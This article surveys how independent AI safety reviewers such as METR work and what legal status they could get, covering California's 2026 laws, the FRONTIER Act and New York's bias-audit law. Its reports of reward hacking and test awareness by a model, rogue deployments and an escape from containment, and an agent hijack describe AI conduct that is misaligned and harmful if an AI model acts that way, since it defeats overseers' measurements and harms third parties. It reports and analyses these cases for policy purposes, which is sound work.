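# Legal recognition and official authority of independent AI safety review bodies

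## What AI safety reviewers do and what official status can give them

An AI safety reviewer is an organisation outside an AI company that examines the company's systems, or how the company manages their risks, and reports its findings. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A reviewer might ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it does things its developer did not intend. Nearly all reviewers work by private agreement with the developer. Official status is new. In September 2026 California became the first US state to recognise such bodies in law, and a bill in Congress would license them.

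### One review, from contract to report

In June, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reported on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could post it.

In return, METR got more than a customer gets. It could query both the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, the kind of remote connection customers' software uses. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working through a problem. OpenAI also sent a set-up guide for outside assessors and written answers to a questionnaire about risk.

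METR then ran its usual suite of software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The result depended on how METR counted cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests, or took forbidden shortcuts, more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave an estimate above 270 hours, beyond what the suite can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400.

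METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI had set in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. Anyone who wants to attach legal consequences to such a finding must first decide whose threshold applies and how to score a model that cheats.

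OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the company would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the exercise for "robust formal oversight or accountability".

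Reviewers have no vote on whether a model is released. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that testing leads to fixes and further tests, and then the developer decides. The developer also largely sets the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before release, narrowed its assessment, and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reviewers' working conditions that several reviewers have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

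### The reviewers

METR is the best known private reviewer. CNBC (2026) reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff, though donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses free computing credit from them. Apollo Research concentrates on whether a model could covertly work against its developer's intentions. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute works on standards for how outsiders should examine AI companies.

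Governments also have evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangers to national security such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Both are government bodies, but they examined OpenAI's systems under voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which ten governments and blocs share methods. The network (2026) considers private evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of the technology, so its members do not see public testing as a replacement for them. Public and private evaluators are also linked through funding and contracts. The UK institute is one of METR's funders, and METR has a contract to assist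 the European AI Office.

### Evaluations and audits

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol was an evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit checks a company's controls or claims against a stated standard. A worrying result in one doesn't imply a worrying result in the other. A model may be very capable in biology even though the company's safeguards work as promised, and a company that ignores its own rules may still produce a harmless model.

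METR has also done something close to an audit, though it had no outside standard to judge against. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument, using some non-public material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own industry body, lists both sorts of work among the uses of third-party assessment: outsiders can confirm a developer's claims and bring independent methods or expertise that its staff lack.

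Evaluation results may not apply outside the test, even when evaluators have more access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test settings. Models increasingly detect tests, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Mallen still considers some findings strong evidence, including that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. A law that relies on evaluations would therefore rely on evidence of mixed quality.

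### Before release, inside the company, and in service

A model can do damage while only its developer's staff are using it, before the pre-release review that gets most of the attention. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined that danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

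The contracts were better than the one for GPT-5.6 Sol because they gave no company the right to approve the public report. But until a participant had approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without readers ever knowing. METR also acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

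Systems already in service need a different kind of review, because a product connects a model to other software. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025 and kept attacking it after release. According to OpenAI, CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone take remote control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

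Reviewers also investigate accidents. In August 2026 OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to help explain how its models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. When a developer publishes a model, reviewers can evaluate it without the company's involvement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists such evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. These evaluations don't show reviewers what happens inside the company.

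### The degrees of official status

A government can leave reviewers as they are or give them some legal status. The table lists these options from the least official power to the most.

| Status | What the reviewer may do | What others may no longer do | What the developer gains or owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Examine public systems, and whatever a developer agrees to show | Nothing changes | Gains whatever credibility the reviewer has; owes what the contract requires |
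| Registration | Appear on an official list | Do the listed work unregistered, if the law makes entry a condition | Can check who is on the list; may have to choose from it |
| Accreditation | Claim proven competence for a defined task | Claim that competence without passing the same check | Gains some assurance about the reviewer |
| Designation | Act as a reviewer the government has named as qualified | Present themselves as designated; they may still review | May gain a legal benefit from using a designated body |
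| Licence | Do a kind of review that the law reserves | Do that kind of review at all | Must use a licence holder for that review |
| Delegated authority | Make or prepare an official decision for the state | Make that decision; they may still advise | Gains or loses the official approval; owes the reviewer cooperation |
| State agency | Review with its own staff and decide | Decide in the agency's place | Owes whatever access and compliance the law demands |

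Real laws mix these types. Registration may involve no judgement of quality, or it may come with conditions that make it resemble accreditation. Adopting AEF-1 is neither registration nor accreditation, since no authority checks the reviewers that adopt it. A legislature can also help reviewers without choosing among them, for example by protecting them from legal action over their research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended such safe harbours for outside evaluators.

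Official designation can be modest in scope. The US AI Safety Institute made an agreement with the data company Scale AI as its first independent model evaluator. Developers of any size could have their models tested by Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. The agreement did not take any rights away from other evaluators.

Licensing is the big step in the table because only it bars unlicensed reviewers from doing the work altogether. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would introduce licensing at the federal level. Designation leaves other reviewers legally free to work, though they may lose clients to the designated body.

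Delegated authority goes further, since the private body exercises a power that belongs to the state. Aviation regulators delegate parts of their certification work, for example. At the far end of the scale, the state does the review itself. The White House prepared a framework in 2026 for vetting frontier models before release, but Forlini (2026) reported that August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that there were no plans to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what it requires of developers.

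### May, must and binds

People who argue about official status often conflate three largely independent questions: whether a body may conduct reviews, whether a developer must submit to them, and whether the results bind anyone.

A licence determines who may do reviews, but licence holders may have no work if no law requires developers to seek one. A law can require review but leave the choice of reviewer open. It can also attach no consequence to the findings, so a developer could receive a damning report and still release the model. Conversely, a law could leave review optional but reward developers that choose it, for instance with a rebuttable presumption, which makes a court accept something as true unless the other side disproves it.

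The term "binding" is also vague unless it is clear whom the finding binds. A finding could stop a release, require an agency to open an inquiry, or affect only a later lawsuit.

Kokotajlo's complaint about bargaining power concerns the duty to submit to review. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be. Official recognition alone would not do that, and it would not have given SecureBio more than four days. When NPR surveyed the field in autumn 2026, no law required such evaluations, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended them for large developers. Judging by Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California's new laws deal mainly with who the reviewers are. One concerns standards for "independent verification organizations" and one creates a registry.

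### The accord of September 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, the developers began to promise more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page White House accord.

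The accord has four layers, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that these controls work, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the reports. The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties, names no supervising agency and creates no certification. Trump called it "morally binding". The signers left open the possibility of making it law, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

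This was a change of attitude in Washington. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. That distrust has little effect under the accord because the companies pick their own auditors, but it would matter a good deal if the government decided who qualifies.

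The companies have since settled the terms by contract. Anthropic paid to bring in staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and is also giving a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Five months earlier, METR had worked under a contract that let OpenAI block conclusions outright. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argued that the new agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

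It is also unclear whether this is the work the accord describes. The accord's third layer calls for an audit of controls. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI counts the November agreements towards its commitments, but the agreements cover different kinds of work. METR will assess monitoring, which is a control, while Goodfire will help to debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Without a stated standard, a company has wide freedom to decide what counts towards its commitments.

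On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 (White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). They also agreed to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

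## The case for and against giving reviewers statutory standing

The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, but each will choose its own and negotiate the terms. Supporters of legislation say private contracts leave some problems unsolved: a developer can shut out a reviewer, outsiders cannot tell a competent reviewer from a poor one, and government lacks the technical capacity to regulate AI by itself. Each problem calls for a different law. Opponents doubt that anyone yet knows enough about testing AI to grant reviewers official status, and they worry that a hasty law would be hard to undo.

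### A right of entry

Supporters of statutory standing argue that only a legal right of access would remove reviewers' incentive to soften their findings. Reviewers need a developer's cooperation to examine internal models, records and staff. A developer that grants access by contract can decline to renew it, so reviewers who hope to return have a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member who backed both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators worry about losing access. "We have to be careful," she quoted them as saying, "because we want them to let us back in." METR has admitted that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested, which suggests that the worry is real. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the reviewers' voluntary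 standard, cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage in a current evaluation.

In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked frontier developers to give reviewers the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk work. They also asked for direct contact with company boards, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and people who run review bodies. The letter is addressed to companies, but it also says that such conditions should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

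Some reviewers do not depend on being invited back. In the discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a nuisance for Redwood but would not threaten its survival. However, some questions can only be settled with a developer's internal records, and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to examine the records of the Hugging Face break-in.

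The argument also has a gap, because official status alone would not give reviewers access to developers. Someone who accepts every premise about access should therefore first want a duty on developers to admit reviewers.

### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much a reviewer's access depends on individual employees. On 8 October 2026 Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, published a letter to the company's safety leadership. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

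In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once had access for work and the IT department had failed to remove it.

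OpenAI rejected this account. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR, in a story republished by KJZZ, that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not say what the further breach was. METR declined to comment.

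Outsiders can't settle who is right. Korbak believes the real reason for his firing was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, rather than his contact with METR. The three researchers maintained that they had dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. By their account, OpenAI changed its mind about contacts it had known of, while by OpenAI's, they had gone beyond what it permitted. In either case, OpenAI alone decided, after the fact, what its staff could tell the reviewer.

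The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR in November. Their other fear, that colleagues would now keep quiet around outsiders, is harder to check.

Giving METR statutory standing, such as a licence, would not have protected Korbak, who worked for OpenAI. A law could instead specify which information employees may share with a recognised reviewer and protect those who answer its questions. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections, and the dismissals are a better argument for those than for a register of reviewers.

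### Who can judge a reviewer

A customer, investor or judge who reads a safety report usually cannot repeat the tests, so they have to trust the reviewer with little evidence of the reviewer's competence. The developer that hired the reviewer has an interest in how that competence is judged, and so do other reviewers. Supporters of accreditation therefore argue that a public authority should decide who is competent.

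The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and handle their funding, because developers now either test their own systems or choose the vendor. This account of current testing is a little too sweeping, since CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are not vendors, but it describes most private reviews. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms.

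Reviewers' attempts to vouch for one another have weaknesses. Bak-Coleman finds that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard requires reviewers to disclose if a competitor owns them but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Reviewers' donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An authority with legal powers could demand such information and strike off a reviewer that hid it.

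Competence is harder for an authority to judge than independence, because it requires a standard of good work. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed people who do AI assurance and found no universally accepted set of standards and no agreement on who should write them. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* (2025) reports that participants from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to do so. A state that began accrediting reviewers now would have to choose one of these organisations to write the standards or write them itself.

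### Regulatory markets

The most ambitious argument for standing offers a way around this problem. The state would specify the results it wants, and private bodies would compete to find ways of achieving them. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) sets out the idea. Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, was then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, was also affiliated with OpenAI. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which a law journal published in 2026, discusses the idea at greater length.

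One argument for licensing private regulators starts from two "deficits". The technical deficit is that governments write rules too slowly, and with too little expertise, to turn aims such as "safe" or "fair" into technical requirements for AI. The usual remedy is to leave the details to industry standards bodies, but many of those details are political choices, such as how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Leaving them to people voters cannot remove creates a democratic deficit. The proposed solution is for elected governments to choose the outcomes and for licensed private regulators to work out how to reach them.

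A "private regulator" here could do more than review its clients. It could write rules for them, monitor them and collect fines, and in one example it might modify the software in a client's self-driving cars. In the terms used earlier, it would hold a licence and some delegated authority.

Hadfield and Clark work through the case of a frontier model that might help someone make a biological weapon:

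1. The government announces when it will license companies to do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It also sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensee.
2. An expert group at the licensing agency applies a general outcome. The review must justify high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make the model increase the ability of non-state actors to produce listed toxins.
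3. Would-be licensees submit their methods. The experts decide whether the methods meet the outcome, and what counts as "high confidence".
4. Each developer picks a licensee and can switch to another. The licensees compete on cost and efficiency.
5. The agency keeps checking the licensees' work and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence. As the experts learn more, they add requirements or numerical measures.

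One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. In theory the licence prevents this, because every licensed regulator must achieve the same outcome and so cannot win clients by offering less safety. The state can also cap each regulator's market share and make it easy for developers to switch, so that no regulator becomes too important for the state to revoke its licence.

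The scheme then depends on whether the state can measure the outcome. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes and see which licensed reviewers have clients with too many. It cannot judge reviewers by counting AI-assisted biological attacks, because even one would be a catastrophe and a year without any is little evidence that the reviews were good. The expert group would have to judge the reviewers' methods, which takes much of the technical skill that government supposedly lacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need in-house experts and robust funding. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as cautionary examples of failed oversight of private bodies.

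Another difficulty is that only a handful of companies build frontier models. The paper suggests that a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, which would be a real saving. But for frontier models, the state could end up licensing about as many regulators as there are developers. The paper concedes that two or three companies could hardly sustain competition among regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be able to lose some. The approach looks stronger for AI used in hiring, banking or cars, where there are many companies and the state can observe more of the results.

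The premise that governments cannot keep up is also open to doubt. Hadfield and Clark themselves describe how China's standards administration quickly turned broad rules on generative AI into usable numerical tests. Developers need one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first and at most 5% of the second. Nobody yet knows how these tests affect quality or cost, and testing whether a model refuses bad questions is much simpler than testing for loss of control.

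### Fathom's voluntary version

Fathom, a policy nonprofit, turned a similar idea into the "independent verification organization", or IVO. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets outcome-based safety standards, competing licensed bodies verify whether AI systems meet them, and developers opt in. Fathom argues that government is too slow and industry can't be trusted to grade its own work, so the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be separate. Fathom says its funding comes from philanthropists and that it takes no corporate donations.

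Fathom's plan differs from the regulatory markets model mainly in letting developers opt in rather than requiring them to buy the service. Developers therefore need a reason to join. In 2025 the incentive was some protection from legal risk in return for meeting a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). A voluntary scheme is easier to pass and helps buyers recognise careful developers, but it does nothing about a reckless developer that stays out.

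Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argues for government involvement on grounds that would hold without any legal reward. He told Axios that certifying bodies would emerge whatever legislators did, and told CNBC that without official oversight these bodies could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". This is plausible, but a licence removes the temptation only if the licensing authority checks the reviewers' work and is willing to revoke their licences. Fathom has since helped draft language for the federal FRONTIER Act, which would go further by making review compulsory for the largest developers.

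### What a certificate would certify

Critics of all these schemes argue that the state should not license people to issue certificates yet. An official certificate should mean that a system has some known property, they say, and the available tests often cannot establish that it does.

A good deal of evidence supports the middle premise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 of a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that each step from one model to a whole system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. METR's estimates for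 GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR scored cheating that it is hard to say which figure a certificate should report.

The weaknesses of current tests do not by themselves justify withholding statutory recognition from reviewers. Developers already use these tests to decide whether to release models, and they do not wait for better science when there is no certificate. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, also find current evaluation practices "strikingly thin", but they conclude that the law should demand continuing evaluation rather than hold back. A state can also recognise a reviewer for a modest task, such as checking whether a company followed its own security procedure, which is easier than determining whether its model is safe.

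The public may mistake an official seal for a judgement on the product when it covers only the reviewer or a few controls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Bauer-Kahan also worries that companies may test models for show, to reassure the public. METR could tell readers not to mistake its contract work for formal oversight, but a state-licensed reviewer would find that harder to say.

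Freedman answers in Axios that certification would mean lower risk than the industry standard, but not zero risk. That fairly describes what a certificate could show, if the public hears it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests, more practically, that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality. A licence alone would not ensure that they share them.

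### New York's bias audits

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects to making assessments compulsory. He told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations assessed to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view, that strong legal requirements can prevent performative testing. New York City has run something close to an experiment on this question.

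New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city can impose civil penalties, but it did not accredit the auditors. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the city's rules also left open how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect and how they should interpret it.

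The main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. City guidance lets a vendor pool data from several employers before an auditor calculates the ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that pooling hides differences between jobs and employers. Suppose a tool strongly favours men for warehouse jobs and, by the same margin, favours women for the same number of office jobs. The pooled ratio could show no disparity even though the tool was heavily biased in both sets of applicants.

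Most employers published no ratio at all. For their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had student investigators look up 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the rest had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be ignoring the law.

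In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", criticising both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies; state auditors re-examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary (reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

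O'Shaughnessy's prediction gets some support from the auditing trade. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe how their auditing firm, Eticas, tailored its broader method to the minimum set of tests the law requires and put the result into software that streamlines compliance for clients who need only those tests. This is evidence from only one firm, and some of those clients might otherwise have bought no audit at all.

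Most of this happened because employers decided for themselves whether the law applied and the city failed to check, not because auditors lacked accreditation. Accrediting auditors would not have helped where employers didn't hire one. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the audits that did take place were competent, or how much accreditation would have improved them.

Legislators could more easily identify frontier developers, since everyone knows who they are. Finding out what those developers run internally is more like New York's problem, because an inspector mostly learns of an unreleased model when the developer discloses it. A law that let developers decide which of their internal systems count would discourage disclosure in the same way.

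### Too many rules, or too soon

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises the association's argument that a California audit regime could further fragment the rules, because national and international AI standards are still developing. A developer that sells one model everywhere might then need a different audit, from a different list of auditors, in each state.

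Regulatory markets could let a company deal with one regulator across several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Some check that training data represents the population, some run statistical tests on the system's output, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Each country keeps its own targets and licenses the regulators it trusts, and a company can choose one licensed in all the countries it cares about. This works if the countries' lists overlap. Freedman similarly told Axios that Fathom's model need not become a patchwork and could spread nationally even without a federal law. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs, so there will soon be some evidence on whether states recognise one another's choices.

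Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement in 2026 calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. Jefferson Public Radio counts these countries, along with California, among the governments that want mandatory audits. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to get the largest companies to follow the statement's safety guidelines. O'Shaughnessy doubts that an international framework can get far until the United States has a domestic one. Governments could also agree that AI should be tested independently without agreeing on whose licences to recognize.

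Another objection is that official recognition may come too early. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised an earlier, voluntary version of one of the California bills as a possible alternative to heavy regulation, but warned against setting expectations too soon about what rules should exist and who should certify compliance. It argued that many of the most pressing questions about AI remain unresolved, that early regulation tends to get ahead of understanding, and that a voluntary body may gradually acquire coercive power. New York's pooled impact ratio shows how official guidance can keep a weak measure in use for a long time.

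Waiting creates a similar problem. Bommasani and colleagues found that early design choices create lasting path dependence, and private choices do this too. The terms that OpenAI and METR negotiate now, and standards such as AEF-1, may become the norm before any legislature votes. California has some time, since its registry need not exist until January 2029. It is better to answer Reason's point by making recognition easy to revise, with licences that expire and tests that an agency can change, than by letting the companies under review write the first rules.

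### What the developers want

Those companies are not resisting the legislation. Anthropic backed both California bills in August 2026, while they were still pending. OpenAI endorsed them on 9 September, the day Governor Newsom signed them, which was probably too late to make much difference to their passage. CNBC reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements but that California could "help establish the rules of the road" in the meantime. Lehane also told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that OpenAI supported its IVO provision. Xinhua reported that OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements.

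OpenAI and Anthropic may both sincerely want outside checks, and both would also benefit from giving reviewers official status. After a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, a finding from a state-recognised reviewer would carry more weight than one from a contractor. A reviewer's official status might also help a developer in court. OpenAI would benefit if a single federal regime replaced the various state ones. Anthropic already pays for embedded evaluators, and a common duty would make its rivals bear similar costs. It has also said that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that their funding should eventually come from pooled or government money. A law could settle those questions for Anthropic's competitors as well, which Anthropic cannot do itself.

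Reviewers have financial interests too. Freedman expects an "influx of capital" into the field, and Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Freedman and Vals AI's chief executive both signed the September letter on evaluators' conditions. Firms that get onto an official list early could do very well, perhaps at the expense of those that don't. The public seems to want testing regardless of who profits: about three in four Californians surveyed by Carnegie Endowment California in spring 2026 said government should require it for advanced models. But they were asked about requiring tests, and no particular way of choosing the testers has yet had the chance to win as much support.

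## How California will register and designate AI reviewers

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside review of AI. They make the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which houses the state's technology department, responsible for registering and designating reviewers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out one particular kind of audit. SB 813 creates an optional higher status, under which GovOps designates a reviewer as an independent verification organization (IVO).

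Neither law requires developers to hire a reviewer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), earlier versions of four California bills required independent audits. The requirement was later removed from all four, including SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and comply with it.

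The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory AI audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and by what standards, so California is writing those rules before it requires any audits. But staff based this conclusion on a letter in which trade groups opposed AB 1405, the bill that would supply some of the missing rules. A register may therefore not persuade those groups to accept compulsory audits.

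### Which work needs a registered auditor

AB 1405 reserves "covered AI audits" for registered auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for its AI and needs to comply with state law. Most of what AI safety reviewers do falls outside this definition because they test models rather than company controls.

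Larkspur is a hypothetical nonprofit with 15 staff in Oakland. It began by testing models for biological risks and has since started checking companies' safeguards. The table applies a plain reading of the definition to its work in 2029.

| Larkspur's work | Must it register? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measures how much a new model helps a novice make a toxin | No | This tests the model's abilities |
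| Downloads a published model and tests whether it deceives users | No | This also tests the model, and the developer takes no part |
| Works out how a developer's agents escaped from a test environment | Probably not | This explains an accident; it becomes a covered audit if Larkspur also checks whether the controls met state law |
| Checks whether a developer followed its published safety framework | Yes | SB 53 obliges large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks |
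| Tests whether a developer's monitoring catches misbehaving agents | Unclear | The answer depends on what the framework promises, and on what counts as an audit |
| Audits a frontier developer under Illinois law | Perhaps | Illinois and California may require the same controls |

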